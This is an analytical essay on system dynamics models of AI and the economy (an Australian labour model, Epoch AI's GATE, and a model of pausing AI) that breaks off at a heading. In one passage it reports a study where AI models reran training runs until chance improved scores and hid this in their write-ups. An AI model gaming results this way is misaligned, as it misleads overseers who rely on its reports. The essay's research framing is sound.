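O grows at a base rate β, which the multiplier η increases as K rises. The researchers drew η as a curve that equals 1 at today's K, about 3.1 when K has doubled and 5 when it has quadrupled. U moves towards LO with a delay of five years. Job creation, λ, initially removes about 31,000 people a year from U, and deaths, m, remove about 2,000.

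The preprint's parameter list gives β as 0.0015, probably a misprint for 0.015. The equations reproduce the published doubling of underuse in the 7% scenario almost exactly with 0.015, but with the printed value underuse would end only about 7% above the baseline.

Total disposable income, in US dollars, depends on how many people work:

income = 86,985 × θ × (L − 0.53U)

The researchers assign no income to the unemployed and 77% of a full income to the underemployed, who outnumber the unemployed 1.6 to 1, so each underused worker subtracts an average of 0.53 of a full income. The multiplier θ lowers average income further as underuse spreads and pushes wages down. If the underused share of the population doubles, θ falls by 20%.

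More capital per worker also raises productivity, which lowers prices. The consumption index is income per head adjusted for these lower prices. The researchers let prices fall by at most 20% and apply the fall to only half of people's income, since things like housing and education don't get cheaper. Lower prices can therefore add at most 11% to what people can buy, while θ can take away up to 39%. These limits come from curves and shares that the researchers chose, and they bias the model towards a fall in consumption whenever underuse rises a lot.

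No two variables in these equations affect each other, so the boundary chart has an empty row:

| | Variables |
|---|---|
| Endogenous | None |
| Exogenous | Population, growth of the capital ratio, job creation rate |
| Calculated from the exogenous variables, with no effect on them | Share that U moves towards, underused workers, productivity, prices, income, consumption |
| Omitted | Extra profits from AI, firms' investment decisions, state policy, public opinion |

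The constant 86,985 accounts for the investment income that people had in 2023, but the model leaves out the extra profits from AI. Any output that AI adds therefore reaches households only as lower prices. Average income would fall less if some of those profits went to shareholders or were taxed to pay for benefits.

The model also omits a link that follows from the definition of K. K is a ratio of capital to labour, so it should rise when people work fewer hours. This point appears in the preprint, but job losses in the model leave K unchanged.

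### The simulated decline

The researchers ran each scenario to mid-2050 with 200 sets of values for the job creation rate, β, the share of income that benefits from lower prices, and the ratio of underemployed to unemployed people. The averages below compare each scenario with the 1.8% baseline in 2050.

| Yearly growth of K | Underused workers | Income per head | Consumption index |
|---|---|---|---|
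| 4% | +38% | −13% | −7% |
| 7% | +100% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | +138% | −32% | −28% |

(For income at 10% growth, the preprint repeats the 7% scenario's average of 25.96%, but the loss in dollars implies 32%.)

In the 7% scenario, income falls by 20.6% to 31.8% in 95% of the runs, and consumption falls by 13.6% to 28.3%. Occhipinti and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. The ranges show how much the results depend on four parameters, while the equations and the curve for η stay the same in every run.

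According to the published article's abstract, underuse doubles from its current level in the 7% scenario. In the preprint, however, it is double the 2050 baseline, which is itself nearly double the 2023 level. The 7% scenario ends with about 5.5 million underused workers, almost four times as many as in 2023.

In the baseline, income per head falls by about an eighth between 2023 and 2050, even though capital per worker grows no faster than it has since 1995. This decline follows from β, which the researchers describe as a "reasoned estimate" and based on plausible projections of underuse. The decline is therefore largely an assumption.

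Most of the fall in income in the 7% scenario comes from θ. The loss of work alone would lower income per head by about 8% against the baseline, and lower pay takes off another 20% of what is left, for a total fall of 26%. That figure therefore depends heavily on the wage curve, which approximates an estimate by Australia's central bank of how wages respond to unemployment. The scenario applies the curve at double or triple today's underuse of labour, far from current conditions.

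In a separate test, the researchers raised K by 11% a year, which they take to represent AI replacing a quarter of current work. Job creation then had to be at least 10.8 times the current rate to keep consumption from falling below the baseline between 2025 and 2045. The published abstract gives the same figure for income per head. The current rate of job creation is only 0.21% of the labour force a year, so 10.8 times that means about 330,000 people a year at first instead of 31,000.

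The equation for U also makes job creation unusually ineffective. If the state found work for 100,000 extra people in one year and then stopped, U would gradually return to its old path, and after ten years only about 13,000 fewer workers would be underused than without the programme. If the model assumed that people usually kept their new jobs, far fewer jobs would be needed to achieve the same reduction in U.

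### A threshold without a feedback loop

The claim of a tipping point rests mainly on a grid of 900 runs that combine growth in K of 2% to 10% a year with job creation at 0.5 to 12 times its historical rate. On a heatmap of the results, a line separates the combinations that leave consumption above the baseline from those that leave it below. The faster K grows, the more job creation it takes to keep consumption above the baseline, and at moderate to high growth even high rates of job creation eventually fail to do so. With K growing by 7% a year and job creation at six times its historical rate, consumption is above the baseline at first but later drops below it.

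But the researchers set both rates by hand. The line marks where one outside rate outweighs the other, and the simulated economy works the same way on both sides of it. Just beyond the line, consumption ends slightly below the baseline instead of slightly above. Deleting income, prices and consumption from the model would not change the path of underuse in any run.

A better test for a self-reinforcing recession is to add a temporary shock. If something unrelated to AI put 100,000 extra people out of work in 2030, a self-reinforcing recession would make the number of extra unemployed people grow, because their lost spending would put others out of work. In this model, the number shrinks to about 13,000 in ten years, for the same reason that extra jobs fade away. The model has no feedback from demand, so k = 0 in the notation of the mixed model, x′ = u + (k − b)x.

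But the decline continues after AI adoption stops growing, which readers could mistake for self-reinforcement. If K stopped growing in mid-2033, ten years into the 7% scenario, underuse would still rise from about 10% of the labour force to about 22% by 2050. This is because the level of K sets how fast O grows, and O grows in proportion to itself whatever happens to workers or spending. O also has no upper limit, so if K kept growing by 7% a year, O would pass 100% of the labour force in the early 2060s, which is impossible.

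Occhipinti and colleagues are fairly open about the model's limits. They meant it to show that a threshold is plausible, not to find where it lies. The model doesn't distinguish between industries, income groups, or well-paid and badly paid new jobs, and it holds the share of people in the labour force constant. They recommend that future research consider feedback loops between economic and social variables, but they don't mention that the recession loop itself is missing. Without that loop, the runs can't show that a self-reinforcing recession is plausible.

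### The loop in words

The same group had already presented the loop as a causal loop diagram in *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2024), where they say that it would operate "in the absence of government intervention". They describe it in more detail in *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. Professionals who lose their jobs compete for lower-skilled work, which pushes wages down. Households then have less to spend, so firms cut jobs even in industries that AI doesn't directly affect. People who keep their jobs become anxious and spend less too. Businesses earn less and reduce their investment.

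The *Bulletin* article also describes an opposing loop, in which moderate AI adoption lowers prices, real incomes rise, and the extra demand creates jobs. The threshold would be the point at which the harmful loop becomes stronger than the helpful one. The hypothesis is reasonable, and a system dynamics model is a natural way to explore it, but the equations contain neither loop. In them, lower prices increase what people can buy but do not create jobs.

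Closing the loop wouldn't necessarily produce the recession. In the mixed model, let x be the percentage of the labour force that AI has put out of work. Suppose that each year AI displaces another 0.5% of the labour force and a fifth of the displaced find new work. If demand has no effect, x settles at 2.5%. If each point of x weakens demand enough to destroy a further 0.25 points of jobs a year, x keeps rising. But weak demand might also lead firms to postpone AI projects, reducing displacement by 0.05 points a year for each point of x, and the state might hire 0.1 points a year for each point of x. With all three responses, x settles at 5%. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

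The *Bulletin* article offers arguments for both outcomes. A stimulus may fail if worried households save the money, and low interest rates may not persuade firms to invest when they expect weak sales for years. But under a job guarantee, one of the policies the article lists, the state would offer a public job to anyone who wanted one, so it would hire more people as more lost their jobs. To represent this, a modeller would make λ depend on U. In the existing model, someone has to choose a higher λ in advance, as with recycling in World3.

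### Does weak demand speed up automation?

Historical data give some support for a reinforcing loop. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs of how earlier technologies replaced workers. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, was stable while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't return to its earlier level. Across 25 occupations that new technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

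So a recession probably leads firms to automate sooner. It is less clear that they automate more in total, because some may make cuts during a recession that they would have made later anyway. If so, the loop would make recessions deeper without much changing the number of jobs that AI eventually takes over.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, expresses the loop as equations. Workers' share of national income falls as AI takes over tasks. It falls further when weak sales cut profits and push firms to automate faster, but it rises when people find new kinds of work. Depending on the strength of these effects, workers' share can hold up, settle at a lower level or collapse. This is much closer to the recession that Occhipinti and colleagues describe. However, Chen's formula for the tipping point isn't reliable, because the proof treats the effect of weak demand as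 stabilising, which contradicts the rest of the argument.

Demand can also restrain automation if firms foresee the lost sales, but the effect is very weak when many firms compete. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that know exactly how much spending their layoffs remove. In its illustrative example, automating a task saves 70% of a worker's wage and removes demand worth 35% of that wage. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and so automate half as much as if demand were unaffected. With ten competing firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss, and by the same formula they automate only 5% less. The firms choose only once, so the model can't show whether layoffs in one year lead to more in the next.

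Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70% of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a human. Unemployment rises less when AI is cheaper because firms lower their prices, sell more and hire more people. This effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. In the Australian model, by contrast, a faster rise in K always means fewer people in work.

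Modellers can also rule out a recession by assumption. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever people don't consume, so nobody in the model can lose a job because customers stopped spending. These assumptions may be acceptable for Wossnig's subject, how to tax the profits from AI, but a model that can't produce a recession is no evidence that one won't happen.

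### American jobs in late 2026

Recent American figures bear on what the model leaves out, though they can't test a projection for Australia to 2050. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The economists also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction.

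Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The layoff count includes only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it misses firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. The construction figure is an estimate of extra work, most of which will end when the buildings are finished.

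Still, building AI infrastructure employs people, and the Australian model doesn't link AI investment to these jobs. Companies' capital spending on AI exceeds $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. This spending adds to demand, but a consumption index doesn't measure it. It also complicates the argument that weak demand would slow displacement by reducing AI investment. If firms cut that investment, they might replace fewer office workers, but builders and electricians would lose work immediately.

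Layoff announcements are also too erratic to show a steady trend. Lichtenberg, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports that employers attributed a record 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Changes in how companies explain their layoffs could account for part of that drop.

The November jobs report shows why a fixed labour force can mislead. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate also fell, by a tenth of a percentage point. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. These figures don't show how much of that decline, if any, was due to AI. But if people lose work to AI and stop looking for another job, they are no longer counted as unemployed, even though they have lost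 that income. In the Australian model nobody can leave the labour force this way, so a modeller who calibrated U to unemployment data could underestimate how many people had lost work.

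## An economic model with AI capability inside and the state outside

In the Australian model, AI adoption grows at a rate the modellers chose. In GATE, a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, AI progress depends on how much the economy invests in it, and AI in turn makes the economy larger. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), calls it an integrated assessment model, a term best known from models that join climate science to economics. GATE has stocks, flows and a large reinforcing loop that includes AI capability, but it isn't a system dynamics model, because investment comes from an optimisation rather than a behavioural rule.

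### From investment to capability and back

The loop starts with spending on hardware. Let Q be the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year:

Q′ = HI − 0.3Q

I is the yearly amount of new hardware, valued at normal prices, and H is the number of operations per year that each dollar of hardware provides. The last term removes 30% of existing capacity each year, as chips fail or become outdated. Buying quickly costs more, partly because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, adding a tenth to capacity in one year costs 1.3 times the normal price, and adding as much capacity as already exists costs ten times.

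Research spending raises H, and it also raises software efficiency, S, which is how much each operation achieves compared with the start of 2025. The equation for software is:

S′/S = θS^(−0.32)R^0.14

R is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant set so that S grows by 70% a year at first. Each doubling of S slows its growth by a fifth, because the easier improvements come first. Doubling the research budget speeds up growth by only 10%. Growth also slows as S approaches a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times its starting level.

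Multiplying Q by S gives effective compute, which the economy divides between training AI systems and running them. Training compute accumulates in another stock, the size of the largest training run, which is the basis of GATE's measure of AI capability. Using more compute to run a system can replace some training. In the paper's example, a system trained with 10³⁰ operations can match one trained with 10³¹ if it can use up to 100 times as much compute on hard tasks.

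Capability, C, then determines the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share at the start, C₀ is the capability at which f begins to rise, and C₁ is the capability needed to automate every task. If C₁ were a million times C₀, for example, each tenfold increase in capability would automate another sixth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start.

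AI does these tasks through "digital workers", units of computing that each do as much as one person. Output, Y, depends on the combined work, W, and on the stock of other capital, K:

Y = AW^0.65 K^0.35

W = (average of w^(−0.65) over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

A is a constant, and w is the number of workers on a task, human and digital together. The negative exponent means that a shortage of work on some tasks limits total output. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities, everyone moved to the other 70%, and K stayed the same, output would be 1.8 times what it was without AI. If AI did 90% of tasks, output would be about 45 times as high.

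The economy can invest part of this extra output in more hardware and research, which closes the loop.

### A planner who knows the future

No firm, investor or government makes decisions in GATE. A single imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and also decides how much effective compute goes into training. The planner tries to maximise:

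∫ e^(−(β − n)t) u(c) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person, u(c) is the satisfaction people get from it, β is the planner's discount rate of 5% a year, and n is population growth of 0.25% a year. To solve the model, the computer typically simulates 160 years with five free choices a year, which makes 800 numbers. It starts from a guess and keeps adjusting all of them until welfare stops improving. It reports only the first 80 years.

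In a system dynamics model, investment would more often follow a rule based on current conditions, such as last year's profits. GATE's planner chooses investment with full knowledge of the future. Investment therefore jumps at the start, before AI has added much to output, in anticipation of tasks that AI will take over years later.

This foresight also complicates the test of stopping AI progress in year 10 to see what continues. The planner would know about the stop from the beginning and would invest less in every earlier year. To simulate an unexpected stop, a modeller would have to halt the run in year 10 and solve the model again from there.

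### What the boundary leaves out

| | Variables |
|---|---|
| Endogenous | Output, consumption, investment, computing hardware, hardware and software efficiency, largest training run, share of tasks automated, digital workers, other capital |
| Exogenous | Population, technology unrelated to AI, land and natural resources, the list of tasks and the computing each needs, the planner's preferences, any taxes or caps on AI |
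| Omitted | Wages and prices, ownership of AI, competition between firms, training data, robots, public opinion, political influence |

Capability is endogenous here. A tax on hardware, for example, would reduce investment and slow AI down. But the user has to set that tax, or a cap on large training runs, and nothing in the simulated economy can lead a government to introduce either. Regulation is therefore exogenous, as recycling was in World3. The *GATE* paper mentions that later versions could include rules that stop AI from replacing lawyers and judges.

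Ownership can't affect the model's results either, because whatever the economy doesn't invest goes to one representative household. The owners of data centres and the people those data centres replace therefore have the same income by assumption.

Suppose a run ends with full automation and far more digital workers than human ones. Consumption per person is very high, so the result is excellent by the planner's standard. The model has no variable for whether people could still win a strike, vote out a government or refuse a decision made by an AI system. A modeller could calculate the human share of all work from the run's results, and its fall towards zero would be a reasonable indicator of people's declining role in the economy, but nothing else in the model would depend on it.

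So growth in GATE can look self-reinforcing, but disempowerment never appears however strong the loop is, so its absence is no reassurance. The results could change a lot with one extra link, in which people's political influence determines how much output they can keep for consumption. Automation might reduce that influence, which would free more output for AI investment and lead to more automation. GATE already includes the step from investment to automation.

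### Growth of 20% or more

Even without any of these additions, the loop produces rapid growth. According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the model's world economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year during automation, which is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Most tasks become automatable within two decades, even under assumptions that Epoch AI considers conservative.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50% to 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more than this.

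These results depend on the generous assumptions that every task becomes automatable with enough computing, that AI needs no robots even for physical work, and that people move immediately to the tasks that remain. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

A more cautious version of the model makes three changes. The planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten, gives a 50% chance that automation will never get beyond 30% of tasks, and can't move workers whose tasks AI takes over. When AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it still passes 30% around full automation. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on one optimistic setting. But the model still has a planner, and none of the changes gives anyone in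 it a reason to oppose AI.

The investment figures are harder to accept. In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The *GATE* paper puts the big AI firms' actual spending on computing in 2024 at around $200 billion. Including uncertainty about automation and the undervalued research lowers the planner's spending only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that investors might expect regulation or punitive taxes, or that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see, but they also take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

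That last inference seems weak. Extra output feeds back into AI through investment, and the model's investment figure for the first year is off by a factor of about a hundred. If real investors respond to profits they can already see, the loop would start much more slowly, even if the planner's choice is the best one.

### Objections from both sides

In one of two outside reviews published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE's treatment of hardware and software but objects that it uses a single fixed number to describe how human and AI work complement each other. AI that first makes experienced staff more valuable may later replace or manage them. GATE's forecasts might not hold if that number changed over time.

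Golub also points out that AI research can cause harm that its funders don't pay for, including political instability and loss of control over weapons. GATE's optional setting for side effects covers only the benefits that research brings to others. If the model included the harms, slowing AI down might be good for society, but in the current version a slowdown can only look harmful. This is a boundary problem as much as an economic one, because the planner can't avoid a harm unless the model has a variable for it.

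The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the model is too cautious. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt calls some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The equations partly support this criticism, since a larger training run has no further benefit once AI can do every task. The model's boundary therefore excludes anything AI might do beyond human ability. Greenblatt also found that the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much milder than the AI progress Greenblatt considers most likely.

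Sceptics of rapid growth have the opposite complaint, that new technology takes time to spread through an economy. Laws, professional rules and public resistance could slow that spread further, and they may matter most in the case GATE describes, where AI spreads over years. GATE also treats output as one good, so people in the model never get enough of what AI makes cheaply and never turn to things it can't make.

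Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions supports a moderate position, in which rapid growth is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. But two opposite errors may not cancel out, because one could be much larger than the other. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would force the model to produce a result chosen in advance. That worry is fair, but leaving the bottlenecks out also influences the result. Epoch AI is more careful in its documentation for the model, where it describes the runs as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own expectations.

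### Does AI speed up AI research?

A modeller who puts capability inside the boundary still has to choose which loop it belongs to. In GATE, AI speeds up AI research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that AI can't rapidly improve its own software in GATE unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

By late 2026 considerable evidence supported the direct link. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimates that the AI company Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR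 saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

The estimate covers one company, and the share due to AI is a guess. Still, a doubling would be very hard to reproduce in GATE, because with an exponent of 0.14 on research spending, software progress doubles only if spending rises about 141-fold. Anthropic's progress and GATE's S aren't quite the same quantity, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

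Experiments give a more mixed picture of what AI can do without people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight research problems. On the other seven, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled every three months among leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

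The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether two AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the published technique, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, mostly by copying earlier methods, and Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer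 models that probably knew the published technique from their training data did better but still didn't match it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, cautions that most tests use narrow tasks where success is easy to check. Real research is messier. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

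This is consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. The speed-up alone makes capability endogenous, but it may not be enough for the loop to sustain itself, just as k in the mixed model can be above zero but still below b.

Jaffe and Sherburn added their result on better choice of experiments to the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The model's earlier estimate of AI's effect on research was below the threshold for self-sustaining progress. With their result included, progress sustains itself under most plausible settings if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable settings, and under none once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. They rightly call these calculations naive extrapolations,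 since their tasks ran on a single chip and gave quick, clear feedback.

The software equation matters because algorithms have been improving quickly. The *GATE* paper concludes from several earlier studies that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given AI task roughly every year. But in GATE this progress depends on research spending and not directly on AI.

A modeller could add the missing link in several ways, all of which put capability inside the boundary but give very different results. *GATE*'s exponent of 0.14 is the product of two numbers: 0.4 for the effect of more researchers, based mainly on data from a chess program, and 0.35 for the effect of extra money on the amount of research work. If AI acts like extra money, making it 100 times as plentiful makes software progress only 1.9 times as fast. If AI acts like extra researchers, the exponent is 0.4 and the same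 increase makes progress 6.3 times as fast. If AI instead raises θ, for example by choosing better experiments, the increase makes progress 100 times as fast.

The late-2026 evidence makes a fixed capability trend hard to defend in a model that covers more than a year or two, except as a baseline for comparison. It is less informative about who could change that trend. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In both forecasts, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but neither covers how governments or the public would respond as this happened.

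## A model of pausing AI with regulation and public grievance inside

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a system dynamics model in which AI capability, public opinion and state policy all respond to one another. In one loop, advances in AI cause harm, harm angers the public, and public anger leads to regulation that slows AI down. The small team built the model in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme, in a project led by Will Petillo. The project aimed to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, partly to help the campaign group PauseAI.

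### Three layers and a lobbying loop

The bottom layer of the model, called reality, contains the technology and the markets that drive AI development. It feeds into perception, which covers the harm AI does now and may do later. Perception feeds into response, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then limits the growth of capability in the bottom layer.

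Capability has its own reinforcing loop, because better AI gives researchers better tools and attracts investment. Safety researchers benefit from the same tools, and more advanced AI gives them more to study. But their methods also have to control more powerful systems, so people can lose control of AI even while safety research improves.

The main balancing loop is political. As AI becomes more capable, people lose some control over it, which raises the risk of future harm. AI companies also leave society to bear more of the costs, which raises present harm. Both the risk and the present harm add to public grievance, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up this last step, and vested interests obstruct it.

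Lobbying creates a second reinforcing loop. Faster AI development makes the economy more dependent on AI, this dependence funds lobbying against a pause, and the lobbying allows development to continue. The loop is stronger when people see AI mainly as a contest between countries. Companies can also weaken the pressure on themselves by making voluntary commitments, so that binding rules seem unnecessary, or by narrowing "safety" to low-stakes problems. Petillo and colleagues think a visible scandal could disrupt both the loop and these tactics.

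Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence (AGI), where many of the model's assumptions break down. The scale also averages single events into a smooth incident rate, although in reality grievance probably jumps after an incident that makes headlines.

Spreading incidents evenly over time can change a model's result a lot if parliament acts only once grievance passes some level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major incident every five years adds 10 points of grievance, which then fades at a proportional rate of 0.5 a year, and that parliament acts at 8 points. The first incident leads to a law. If the modeller instead spreads the same incidents evenly, as 2 points a year, grievance settles at 4 points and parliament never acts.

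### What got into the model

| | Variables |
|---|---|
| Endogenous | AI capability, safety research, control over AI, present harm, future risk, public grievance, activism, lobbying, domestic and international regulation |
| Exogenous | Parameters that the user sets, other fixed values in the model's code |
| Omitted from the core loops | Individual incidents, capability beyond full AGI, benefits that make people favour AI, people's loss of political influence |

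Whether activism counts as inside the model boundary is a judgement call. Petillo and colleagues list it among interacting political forces, which suggests that grievance affects it, but they don't explain in their overview what makes it grow.

The top row contains all three contested variables (capability, policy and opinion). GATE has only capability inside its boundary, and the Australian labour-market model has none of the three. The exogenous row is less informative than it looks, because it includes the strength of many links in the top row. Users move sliders to match their own beliefs and can change other values by editing the code.

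The model grew so quickly that the team needed a rule for what to include. Each variable had to help fill out a feedback loop from one of the team's causal stories, which were plain-language accounts of how AI development and politics affect each other. Each story had to concern governance that limits capability and have support in published research.

This rule favours explanations by feedback before anyone runs the model, because a cause that belongs to no loop is hard to include except as a fixed parameter. A financial crash that cuts AI investment, or an election decided by the price of food, could affect AI policy more than grievance about AI does, but neither would help to complete a loop. If feedback then explains the course of regulation in the finished model, that is partly because of how the team chose its variables.

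The brief adds another bias by asking for the loops "that would need to exist" for countries to coordinate. That is a sensible way to plan a campaign, but the loops a treaty would require may not exist. The team included several forces that work against a pause, such as lobbying and voluntary commitments, so the model doesn't show only what campaigners hope for. The brief also says that the model won't be built on the assumption that a treaty is the best intervention.

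The team had a stricter rule for adding detail. It expanded a variable into a more detailed part only if the variable mattered to the behaviour of the whole system, its results departed from known real-world patterns, and correcting this required more inputs. This rule is good, and it would have been even better for choosing which variables to include, because it refers to evidence from outside the model.

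### Judging the output by intuition

Petillo and colleagues acknowledge that combining so many uncertain and controversial claims makes the result somewhat arbitrary. They used their own sense of what was plausible as a constraint, and when a run produced something they found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it.

This reverses Forrester's case for simulation. If people do misjudge how a system will behave, as Sterman's department store experiment suggests, their intuition about behaviour is a poor basis for correcting a model's structure. A surprising run might reveal a mistake in the model, but it might also be the model's most useful result.

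The procedure also makes the output weak evidence. The team revised the model until its results looked plausible, so their plausibility no longer counts in the model's favour. Unlike Moore and colleagues with their climate model, Petillo and colleagues did not vary the parameters systematically to see which results survive, citing a lack of time and suitable tools. They do write that results which depend on precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error.

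Petillo and colleagues defend the model by saying that they belong to a school of modellers who value the diagram more than the simulation's output, which they use to check consistency. Other modellers treat the simulation as the product and the diagram as a step towards it. The team also found that putting numbers on vague ideas made them less certain, contrary to the common complaint that it creates false certainty. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined once they had to make them precise enough to calculate with, and their list of things they knew they didn't know grew longer. Someone who disagrees with the model can look for the particular link that is missing or wrong.

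This defence is partly convincing, because a diagram can be useful even if nobody believes its curves. But some of the findings go beyond the diagram. For example, Petillo and colleagues suggest that the speed and openness of the response to incidents are among the most powerful governance variables in the model. Testing that ranking would take the sensitivity analysis they left for later.

### When regulation catches up

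Petillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model, in which a limiter tries to catch up with a capacity that reinforces itself. They found that a single ratio decides whether capacity ever stops growing. The equations below are a reconstruction that reproduces their result, and may differ from the ones they used:

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

C is AI capability, and L is the level of capability that regulation can contain. The gap between them, C − L, drives both equations. The constant a is the rate at which the gap turns into more capability, and k is the rate at which it turns into more regulation. (In the mixed model, k was the strength of the feedback. Here it plays the part of the recovery rate b.) Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

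(C − L)′ = (a − k)(C − L)

So the gap changes at the rate a − k. If k/a is below 1, the gap and capability both grow exponentially. If k/a is 1, the gap stays the same and capability grows in a straight line. If k/a is above 1, the gap closes and capability levels off. The table uses a = 0.4 and a starting gap of 1.

| k | k/a | Rise in C after 10 years | Rise in C after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
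| 0 (L fixed) | 0 | 53.6 | 2,980 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.96 |

In the last row, C rises by a total of 2 and then stops. Whenever k is larger than a, the total rise is the starting gap divided by (k/a − 1). Doubling both a and k makes everything happen twice as fast but leaves the total rise unchanged. This agrees with the team's finding that the other variables affect the timing and the final level but not the shape of the curve.

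In the first row, the modeller treats regulation as a fixed outside policy. Capability then runs away whenever it starts above L, whatever the value of a. A modeller who drew the boundary there would conclude that regulation can't stop AI, but the model gives regulation no way to respond.

Entering a fixed timetable for regulation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a modeller records the path of L from the run with k = 0.6 and feeds it in as outside data. C follows the same curve, so both versions fit the same history. But if C starts 0.01 higher, the version with the timetable ends up 0.55 above the original curve after ten years and 30 above it after twenty. With responsive regulation, the gap never exceeds 0.03.

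Capability may still level off too late. The assumptions break down when capability reaches 1 on the team's scale. If C starts at 0.5 and L at 0.3, k/a has to be above 1.4 for capability to stay below 1. With a ratio of 1.2, C would approach 1.5, which has no meaning on the scale.

The route from an incident to a law also has many steps, and Petillo and colleagues expect some of the pressure to be lost at each one. If k would be 0.6 without losses, but each of four steps passes on only 80% of the pressure, k drops to 0.25, which is below a, so capability runs away. Even without these losses, if regulation with k = 0.6 starts to respond two years late, C rises by 5.7 in total instead of 2. The team therefore thinks transparency laws such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act could matter more than their modest content suggests, if they help governments react sooner.

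Some steps could amplify the pressure instead. People may react to an incident more strongly than its direct harm justifies, perhaps because of what it implies about the future, and politicians may do more than voters demand. If one step doubled the pressure in the example with four losses, k would be 0.49 and capability would level off again.

Someone still has to choose values for a and k. Moving policy inside the boundary replaces an assumption about what governments will do with an assumption about how strongly they respond. The second assumption is better because it allows for surprises and people can look for evidence about it.

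### Signs of a response in 2026

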